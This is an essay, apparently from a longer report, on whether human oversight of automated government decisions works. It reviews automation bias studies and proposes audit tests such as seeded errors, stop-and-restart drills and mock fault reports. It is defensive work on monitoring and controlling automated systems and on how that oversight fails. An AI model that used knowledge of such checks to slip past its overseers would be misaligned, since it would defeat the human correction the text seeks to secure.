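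Personal preferences also affected the choices, so an override does not always correct an error. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's reliance on AI depended on whether it supported what they already believed.

### How strong is the evidence for automation bias?

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in what they judged, such as whether a stranger would commit another crime. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their own jobs.

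This is a good reason not to apply the older laboratory results directly to officials. But the teachers in Greece were also experts doing their own kind of work, and they showed the label effect a year after that survey. Knowing the job probably reduces automation bias without removing it.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight. As a result, the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own impression as independent evidence, although both can rest on the same features of an image. Officials can make the same mistake when they and the software rely on the same register.

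Judges seem to rely on algorithms even less. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that the first field trial of a risk assessment tool, with 1,891 cases, found no effect on the main outcomes. It also cites a study in which the influence of automated recommendations declined over time, and concludes that there is no sign that judges use such tools as a mental shortcut. These findings ease concerns about automation bias, but a judge who pays little attention to a tool may not notice its errors.

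Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers in public employment offices predictions of how long each jobseeker would stay unemployed. The aim was for them to put more effort into jobseekers at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers updated their beliefs and redirected their effort, but not as intended. An authority therefore cannot infer from a job description how its officials will use a system's output.

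### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many laws allow an authority to use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a person has some control over the result. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that lawmakers treat the person's presence as making the algorithm acceptable, but have hardly examined whether people can do what the law expects of them. If they cannot, he argues, the rule makes matters worse, because it reduces scrutiny of the algorithm without solving the problem that caused concern.

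Michigan's fraud findings fit this argument, because the state later reversed 44% of those an investigator had looked at. At the time, the agency could truthfully have said that staff had reviewed these cases. The findings the computer made alone were wrong even more often, so the investigators may have prevented some errors, but the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways.

The experiment with recruiters and bankers also supports Green. A professional made every choice, which would have satisfied a rule requiring a human decision, but women were still at a disadvantage when the model discriminated.

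One reply is that poor oversight is a design problem. People might do much better if they decided before seeing the recommendation or had an easier way to check it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes such interface changes as attempts to make people think harder about AI recommendations. The paper also stresses that even when people have formal authority, a system can shift their attention, confidence and sense of responsibility.

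This reply weakens Green's argument only where the better design works in practice. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, sensibly concluded in a policy brief on the then-proposed EU AI Act that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. Such tests still seem uncommon. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), one of the researchers behind the experiment with teachers complains that people tend to assume oversight works instead of testing it.

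Green's argument applies most directly to laws that require only that a person be involved in the individual case. It applies less to a duty to monitor whether decisions are correct, like the one in section 28 c of the Finnish act, because that duty concerns the results. But such a duty can also give false reassurance if officials examine cases as superficially as the tax offices in Rhineland-Palatinate did, because the number of cases examined would still look normal.

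### Do better working methods help?

**Deciding before seeing the result** has the most direct support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that search software for security flaws, summarises the research on people and reports that this method reduces over-reliance. The experiment with benefits caseworkers gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. If the control group had been checkers who decided before seeing the result, they would have contradicted at least 75% of the wrong answers to easy questions, while those who saw the wrong answers corrected about 30%.

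The advantage may be larger than these figures suggest, because a blind check misses an error only when the official independently makes the same mistake as the software. If the official reaches a different wrong answer, the two results still disagree, and the third person who compares them will look at the case.

But the control group got 49% of all the questions right. If the invented agency used checkers like these, they would disagree with about half of the software's correct decisions, and the third person would have to examine around 1,000 cases in a sample of 2,000. Specialists who make mistakes in 5% of cases would produce about 100 such disagreements, which would take 50 hours to examine at half an hour each. Blind checking therefore needs officials who know the relevant law well.

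Hiding the software's advice at first may also cause an official to ignore some good advice when she decides a real case. This hardly matters in a system check, because the aim is to test the software rather than benefit from its help.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, studies have found that explanations can increase over-reliance on a machine's answers, but reduce it when checking an answer is easy compared with solving the task from scratch. A precise reason, such as the date the software used in the custody case, therefore helps the official as well as the mother, because he can quickly compare it with the form.

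The recruiters and bankers saw how the model rated every characteristic of each applicant, including gender, but still followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers verbatim passages from the rules so that they can verify an answer themselves, but were still investigating whether this improves accuracy. They are more sceptical of warnings about a system's limits, which have had little effect in earlier research and may make people distrust correct advice.

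Giving officials more time per case may not be enough on its own, though it is a plausible remedy because people check less under strain. As far as the design shows, the caseworkers had no time limit, yet those who saw a suggestion took no longer than the others. An authority that doubles the time for each case should therefore also specify what officials must do with it, such as comparing every date with the original document.

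The experiments provide more evidence about experience than about training. Years on the job were only weakly related to the caseworkers' accuracy. In a medical experiment by Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), physicians did not use the available information to correct an AI system's wrong classifications. They did no better than the lay people in an earlier study by the same researchers, according to DHInsights. Neither result shows that training in how a particular system fails would be useless. The tax office in Rhineland-Palatinate said that its officials changed more returns after training, but that is an improvement only if the changes were correct.

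The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. An authority that checks samples blind can easily give its officials this feedback, because someone has already worked out the correct answer in each case where an official and the software disagreed.

Rotating checkers might prevent them from getting into the habit of agreeing. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers answered faster as the test went on, and that those who had agreed with the chatbot more often were more likely to agree again. This could be a habit that a change of task might interrupt. It could equally mean that some people are more trusting, as the researchers suspect, in which case it would make more sense to have two people check the same case. Neither finding tests rotation directly,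 and newly arrived checkers know the rules less well.

### From one recommendation to a whole system

In most of these experiments, a person sees one recommendation and makes the final decision. A supervisor of a fully automated system receives no recommendation. She has to find faults after the decisions have gone out, by checking a sample, a table of refusal rates or a list of complaints. Errors of omission are probably her greater risk, because when nothing signals a problem, she has no particular reason to look anywhere.

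After their 45 questions, the caseworkers estimated how accurate their chatbot had been. Their estimates had almost no relationship to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Some of the chatbots had been right barely half of the time and others always. Caseworkers who use a system every day may therefore have little idea how often it is wrong, and an authority should not treat their confidence in it as evidence that it is accurate.

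The physicians had to decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. In the second experiment, the treatment had no effect, so patients recovered equally often with and without it. Vinas and colleagues report that the physicians missed even this plainer pattern.

The physicians' task resembles that of a caseworker who hears one complaint after another. A supervisor can count cases instead of relying on impressions from individual complaints. If 50 of 100 patients receive a treatment and 30 recover in each half, anyone comparing the two results would doubt that the treatment works. A table of refusals by custody arrangement allows the same kind of comparison in a benefits system.

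People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) call this the prevalence effect in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They studied people who label medical images, but an official who has found nothing wrong in 500 benefit files is in a similar situation. Fixing a system's common faults therefore makes the remaining ones harder to spot, and the agency needs a larger sample to compensate.

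None of these experiments asked participants to find a hidden fault in a decision log. They did not measure how often an official who decides a case again from the statute recognises the software's error, or whether someone who finds three similar errors suspects a common cause. They also did not test whether a supervisor who sees an unusual refusal rate opens the right files and then tells the person who can stop the system. The audit in Rhineland-Palatinate comes closer to the real task, but it measured how carefully officials worked, not what share of the errors they found.

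It is easier to measure whether human checkers notice errors when software applies written rules than it is for many AI systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that often nobody knows the correct outcome, for example when people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair. It is then difficult to prove that a machine misled its overseer. But the law on child benefit usually provides a correct answer, so an authority can count how many wrong decisions its checkers let through.

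## How can one verify that supervision is possible and works?

An auditor can verify supervision by having people carry out each step on cases whose correct outcome is known. Watching the responsible official stop a test copy of the system gives the auditor much better evidence than a manual stating that she can. In its guide, the NSW Ombudsman likewise asks for human involvement "in practice, not just on paper".

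Each of the five conditions of supervision (a usable log, understanding, time and authority, a way to stop the system, and a way to correct past decisions) can have its own test. Time and authority need a test each, because an official may have enough time to find an error but no power to act on it.

### Reconstructing and predicting decisions

To test the log, the auditor draws 59 past decisions at random and obtains their log entries without the results. Someone who does not run the system works out each result by hand, using only the data and the rule version in the log, and compares it with the letter the party received. If all 59 match, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 95% of decisions can be reproduced from the log. A mismatch means that the log lacks something or that the software does something the rules do not describe.

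The auditor should also ask the agency to run a search, for example for every refusal since January in which custody changed mid-month, because the agency would need to run such a search in a look-back review.

Outsiders also need the log. According to Ferrari Zumbini, a judge who suspects discrimination must be able to analyse the data that the system processed, and a data protection authority must be able to follow the decision in detail. It is therefore a good idea to give some of the 59 entries to someone who has never seen the system.

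To test the responsible official's understanding, the auditor invents 20 applications, mostly in pairs that differ in one fact, such as whether the parents separated on the 1st or the 14th of the month. Before anyone runs them, the official writes down what the law requires and what she expects the software to do. If her two answers differ, she already suspects a fault. If the software does something she didn't expect, she has to find out why, and she may ask a lawyer or a programmer for help.

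### Stopping the system and deciding by hand

The 2025 paper *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* matches the act's requirements with ways of checking them. One check is to confirm that a human operator can take control at any time during operation. At the invented agency, the responsible official would run this check on a test copy of the system, without the supplier's help. She first diverts all shared-custody applications, then halts the whole system and restarts it, while the auditor keeps submitting invented applications. No decision should go out after the halt, and no application should disappear or receive two decisions after the restart.

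Caseworkers then decide ten of the diverted applications with the software switched off, which some may never have done before. The auditor also has to work out whether the agency has enough caseworkers. About 11 shared-custody applications arrive each day, and at half an hour each they take five and a half hours. All 548 daily applications would take 274 hours, the work of about 37 full-time employees, so after a complete halt the agency would need a plan for which families to serve first.

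The official's rights on a test copy may differ from her rights on the real system. The auditor should check that the official's account and her deputy's have the same rights on the real system as on the copy.

### Placing known errors among the review cases

A seeded error is a known error that an auditor places among review cases to see whether the checkers find it. Airports already use this method in Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious threats at unpredictable intervals into the X-ray images that security staff are screening. Staff learn at once whether they noticed the threat. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS briefing on which the data protection supervisor later based its checklist, recommends Threat Image Projection as a model for keeping supervisors alert.

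To test whether checkers catch wrong decisions, the auditor at the benefits agency copies 40 closed cases and puts a different error in each decision. One uses the wrong custody date, another pays for only one twin, and a third pays too much. A lawyer confirms that every altered decision is wrong. The auditor then spreads the copies across the year's sample of 2,000 cases. Checkers know that the sample contains planted errors but not where they are, and the altered copies don't trigger any letters or payments. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a test in which half of the files were wrong would make the checkers look better than they are.

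If the agency's software selects the files for review, the auditor should also add the altered cases before that selection, because reviewers cannot find errors in files they never receive. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on assurance for AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers.

Suppose the checkers find 31 of the 40 errors. The detection rate is 31/40, or 78%, but with only 40 errors it could easily have come out higher or lower by chance. The Wilson method gives a range for the true rate that works well even for small samples. With p for the observed rate (0.775), n for the number of seeded errors (40) and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are:

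[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

= (0.775 + 0.048 ± 0.138) / 1.096

The true detection rate is therefore probably between about 62% and 88%. If the agency required a rate of 80%, it still would not know whether its checkers meet that requirement. Seeding four times as many errors would roughly halve the range. For example, if the checkers found 124 of 160 seeded errors, the range would be 70% to 83%.

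Checkers may also catch some types of error less often than their average rate. If 20 of the 40 errors were wrong dates and 20 were misread law, the checkers might have found 19 of the dates but only 12 of the legal errors. The range for their detection rate on legal errors is then 39% to 78%, so they should probably not be the agency's only protection against such errors.

The agency can also use the detection rate to estimate how many errors its ordinary checks miss. If the same checkers find 12 real errors in the 2,000 cases, the sample probably contained 15 or 16, though the range above allows for anything from 14 to 19. This estimate assumes that the seeded errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones. Auditors can make that more likely by copying errors the agency has made.

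### Sending a mock report and correcting a test batch

To test escalation, the auditor invents a fault and has three people report it. A caller tells the call centre, a programmer opens a ticket, and a technician at the supplier writes to the agency. The auditor notes when each report reaches a new person and what information gets lost on the way. Only the head of the agency knows about the exercise in advance, and the auditor reveals it before anyone changes the real system. If a report takes nine days to arrive, a real fault like the one affecting twins would have produced about 99 wrong decisions in that time.

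For the last test, the auditor copies 200 past decisions into a test system and uses a single fault to make 30 of them wrong. Staff receive a description of the fault but no list of the affected cases. They must find the 30 decisions, recalculate them, draft the letters and name the legal provision that allows the agency to reopen each one. The auditor also counts how many of the 170 correct decisions they change. If the work takes 45 hours, or an hour and a half per wrong decision, the agency can expect to spend about 495 hours correcting a real fault that produced 330 wrong decisions.

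| Condition | Test | Pass | What a failure implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable log | Reconstruct 59 decisions and search for one type of case | All results match the letters, and the search finds every case | The agency cannot find everyone affected by a fault and must repair the log first |
| Understanding | Predict the results of 20 invented applications | At least 18 correct, and an explanation for the others the same day | The official needs training or a colleague; if nobody can explain the results, the rules need simplifying |
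| Time to check | Find 40 seeded errors | At least 31 found | "No errors found" means little until the agency improves its checking and repeats the test |
| Authority to act | Send three mock reports | All reach the responsible official the same day, and she orders a measure by the end of the next | The agency must change the route on which the report stalled, or give her more power |
| Ability to stop | Divert one type of case, then halt and restart | No decision goes out after the halt, and no application gets lost | The system should not decide alone until the agency has fixed this |
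| Ability to correct | Correct 30 wrong decisions among 200 | All 30 corrected and the other 170 unchanged | The agency should automate only decisions whose errors do little lasting harm |

These pass marks are suggestions, since neither the Finnish act nor the AI Act sets any. The mark of 31 seeded errors, for example, is the lowest score at which the bottom of the range stays above 60%. An authority may have good reasons to choose other marks, but it should write down the marks it chooses before the tests.

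The six tests would take the invented agency about 150 hours by a rough estimate, compared with 1,000 for its yearly random sample. The agency should repeat the relevant tests after a major update or when key staff leave.

People who know that a test is coming may work more carefully than usual, and an agency can pass all six tests even if nobody has opened the log since the last audit. The auditor should therefore also look for evidence of ordinary supervision over the past year by checking when the responsible official last searched the log, which tickets she received, and what she did about them.

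### Why few overrides prove little

Authorities often measure human supervision by how frequently people override the software. This figure is easy to collect but hard to interpret. For example, Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could mean that the recommendations were usually right or that the officers rarely questioned them.

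Three invented offices show how little an override rate of 5% reveals. Each handles 1,000 cases:

| Wrong results from the software | Wrong results that officials overturn | Correct results that officials overturn | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| 10 | 5 | 45 | 50 |

All three offices would report 50 overrides. Seeded errors distinguish the first office from the second, because officials in the first would find nearly all of them and those in the second only about a quarter. To recognise the third, the auditor also has to count how often officials reject correct results.

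With both figures, one can estimate the software's error rate. Let d be the share of wrong results that officials overturn and f the share of correct results that they overturn. If the software is wrong in a share e of cases, the override rate is:

e × d + (1 − e) × f

Suppose officials override 5% of results, find 77.5% of seeded errors and wrongly reject 1% of correct results. The software's error rate is then e = (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.775 − 0.01), or about 5.2%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the seeded errors represent real ones, but the error rate could not be estimated from the override rate alone.

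*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write and test software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not really reviewing anything. Another approach is to audit a sample of the cases in which people agreed with the machine, to check for rubber-stamping. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the known remedies, along with requiring people to give reasons whether they agree or disagree.

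Authorities should not set a target for how many automated decisions staff override, because staff who are short of the target will override decisions to meet it, whether or not the software was wrong.

### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS published its checklist for EU institutions in May 2026. The first part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and the second to systems with operators who can intervene.

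The EDPS suggests defining indicators such as the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and reporting them to management. It also suggests recording how often operators agree or disagree with one another, how quickly they react, and how well they decide without the software's support. Another suggestion, a form of seeded error, is to introduce anomalies regularly and record each operator's speed and accuracy. It adds that such exercises must not harm anyone or make the operators' own work worse.

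But the checklist sets no thresholds for these indicators. An authority that has defined an error detection rate can tick the box even if the rate turns out to be 20%. The EDPS says that the checklist is not a formal compliance test and does not determine where the law requires human oversight.

The checklist is most useful before the six tests. If the responsible official's job description does not mention a power to override, the agency can correct that in an afternoon without waiting for a mock report to fail.

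### Checklists or experiments?

How regulators should test compliance with the AI Act's rules on human oversight is disputed. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes options ranging from checklists to experiments.

An auditor can use a checklist to ask, for example, whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether a stop button exists. This is quick, and companies and authorities already know the procedure from other audits. But every answer may be "yes" even if the overseer misses most errors. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, since one could always add an item about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift.

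In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice and correct wrong outputs. Researchers can also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining a result. This method measures what overseers actually do. According to Langer and colleagues, however, it requires specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, a single study is often not enough, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody knows how often to repeat the experiment, or whether each update or change of staff calls for a new one.

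They suggest combining the methods, perhaps by adding an experiment when a checklist's result is not clear enough. This would save money, but a checklist can also give a clear answer that is wrong. Polish employment offices could truthfully have ticked a box for "advisers can override the system", although some managers forbade advisers to do so. Every serious audit should therefore include a small practical test, even when the checklist shows no problems.

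The argument about cost is also weaker for systems that apply written rules. Finding out which type of explanation generally works best takes a research project, but a lawyer and an auditor can, given some time, test whether the checkers at one agency notice 40 known errors, because the statute determines the right answers. The test would reveal little about other agencies, which is acceptable because the auditor is assessing only this one.

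For other systems, the right answer may be in dispute. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible. When they wrote, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and the international bodies ISO and IEC were still developing standards on the subject.

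*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist of guiding questions, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust results outside a few predefined situations. These questions are more precise than simply asking whether there is human oversight, but someone still has to check whether the answers are true.

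Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is a stricter standard than detecting errors. An official who spots 78% of wrong decisions has not helped the families affected if nobody acts on her reports, so the mock reports and the test corrections belong in the procedure too. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the correction of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which people follow aggregate results over days or weeks and change the system. An audit of fully automated decisions that examined only the correction of single outputs would miss most of the supervision that matters.

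### Who can verify

The authority's own internal auditors have the best access. They can use the test copy, talk to staff every day and spread seeded errors over a whole year. But they usually report to the head of the authority, who may not want to hear that a prestigious system has to stop.

Audits may come too late. HMRC, the British tax authority, wrongly stopped some families' Child Benefit during an initiative against fraud and error. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* criticises HMRC for taking key decisions without sufficient scrutiny and for not formally assessing the risks. HMRC later commissioned an internal audit and now has a more controlled approach, but an audit before the wider rollout would have been more useful to the affected claimants. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in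 compensation, about £63 each.

National audit institutions examine public bodies from outside and choose many of their own topics. Those of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have jointly written a guide, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, because public auditors had limited guidance. The guide draws on pilot audits and includes a catalogue of audit questions, according to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a page about the guide by the German institution, the Bundesrechnungshof. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* reports that public demand for such audits grew in the Netherlands after a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a fraud detection system, breached European law.

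The guide covers machine-learning models, which are not what most public auditors encounter. In *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, the UK's National Audit Office says it was not coming across many examples of machine learning in public decisions. To audit a benefits system with written rules, an auditor needs the older skills of checking IT systems and legal compliance at least as much as knowledge of machine learning.

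A recent Australian audit shows what outside auditors can find out and what they may leave unanswered. In Queensland, cameras photograph drivers, and software looks for mobile phones and unfastened seatbelts. A person at the supplier reviews each suspected offence, and the state's revenue office reviews it again before issuing a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 and passed 2.7 million to the supplier's reviewers. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that about 114,000 fines followed.

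That is roughly four fines for every 100 assessments that people reviewed. The reviewers evidently reject some cases, and the auditors noted that sending them so many lets them check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves. But one cannot tell from these numbers how many innocent drivers both reviewers failed to clear, because a high rejection rate is as ambiguous as a low one. The Queensland Audit Office acknowledged the weekly audits and quarterly performance reviews but concluded that the transport department still had to assess whether its safeguards were complete and effective. A simple way to start would be to seed the reviewers' cases with photographs of drivers holding, say, a wallet.

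Auditors in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate re-examined tax assessments that officials had already checked. An audit institution can therefore test the work of human checkers as well as read the rules for it.

Data protection authorities can demand information from a public body that processes personal data and, under Article 58 of the GDPR, order it to change or stop the processing. Most audit institutions can only make recommendations. But data protection authorities are not generally tasked with checking whether software applies benefits law correctly, and they may depend on what the public body tells them. The Dutch regulator's survey of the tax administration's selection tools had gaps because the administration did not know the answers.

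Courts are independent and can issue binding rulings, but only after somebody sues. Italian administrative courts may require an authority to hand over source code or technical documentation, according to Ferrari Zumbini. She also observes that administrative courts are beginning to ask whether an authority thoroughly verified the system behind a decision. An agency that keeps dated records of its tests, including the failed ones, could present them as evidence.

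| Verifier | Access | Independence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Daily access to logs, staff and the test copy | Weak, because it usually reports to the head of the authority | May keep bad results inside the authority |
| Audit institution | Files and systems, usually during an audit | Strong | Returns rarely and mostly makes recommendations |
| Data protection authority | Information about the processing of personal data | Strong, and guaranteed by EU law | Does not generally check whether decisions follow benefits law |
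| Court | Evidence relevant to the case | Strong | Acts only when somebody sues, often years later |

It makes sense for internal auditors to run the tests every year and for an outside institution to repeat a few at short notice. Publishing the results would make them harder to suppress. The EDPS presents a similar proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux. He wants institutions to disclose the results of empirical tests of human oversight, and to rotate auditors or limit their terms so that they do not grow too close to the organisation they examine.

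### What changes with a learned model

If a log contains the applicant's data and the exact version of the learned model, an auditor can usually run the calculation again and get the same score. But repeating the calculation does not explain why the score was not higher or lower, or show whether it was right.

Ferrari Zumbini describes this as a reversal of legal reasoning. An official normally starts with the rule and arrives at a result, but with such a model the authority gets the result first and must then look for the reasons.

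Technical tools offer some help. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each piece of data contributed to a score, and a counterfactual explanation shows the applicant which change would have altered the result. But the EDPS warns that these tools have limits, especially in unusual cases, and cannot fully replace a model that people can understand directly, such as a decision tree. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants and made worse choices when they received a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation. An auditor should not accept on-screen explanations as proof that the official understands the model.

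The responsible official could predict where the model will do badly, instead of predicting single results from rules. She writes down the highest error rate she would accept and the groups of applicants for whom she expects the most errors. The auditor compares both with the model's results on past cases that experts have carefully decided. Changing one fact in an invented application, such as the applicant's nationality, also shows whether that fact affects the score.

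Seeded errors work less well when nobody can say what the correct score is. The auditor can still plant errors that nobody would dispute, such as a wrong year of birth or another person's score. Checkers who find them are paying attention, but they might still miss a score that is slightly unfair to older women.

Errors are also harder to correct in a trained model than in a system that follows written rules. With written rules, staff can run past cases through the repaired software and look for differences. Retraining a model may change thousands of scores, and a changed score does not prove that the old decision was wrong, so someone may have to decide each of those cases again.

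### When the system should not decide alone

Sometimes the right conclusion is that a system must not issue decisions without an official's approval. This is clearly the case if nobody can stop the system or divert cases from it. It is also the case if nobody can tell its wrong decisions from its right ones, or if its errors do serious harm that the authority cannot undo, such as the felling of a forest. Gaube and colleagues accept that effective oversight may not be humanly possible in some situations. They consider it especially dangerous to make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, because this creates an illusion of control.

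For the same reason, adding an official does not always solve the problem. Suppose the software gets 50 out of 1,000 cases wrong and officials never overturn correct decisions. Officials who find 78% of the errors would leave about 11 wrong decisions, while those who find 30% would leave 35, even though every letter would name an official as having checked the decision. If the seeded errors show that officials cannot spot the mistakes, they should decide the cases themselves before they see the software's result, or the authority should stop using the software for those cases.

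The finding can apply to only part of the system. At the benefits agency, the agency might find that supervision works for ordinary families but not for parents who share custody. One employee could then decide the 11 applications a day from those parents by hand while the software continues with the rest. The software can take these applications back once the agency passes the tests it had failed.
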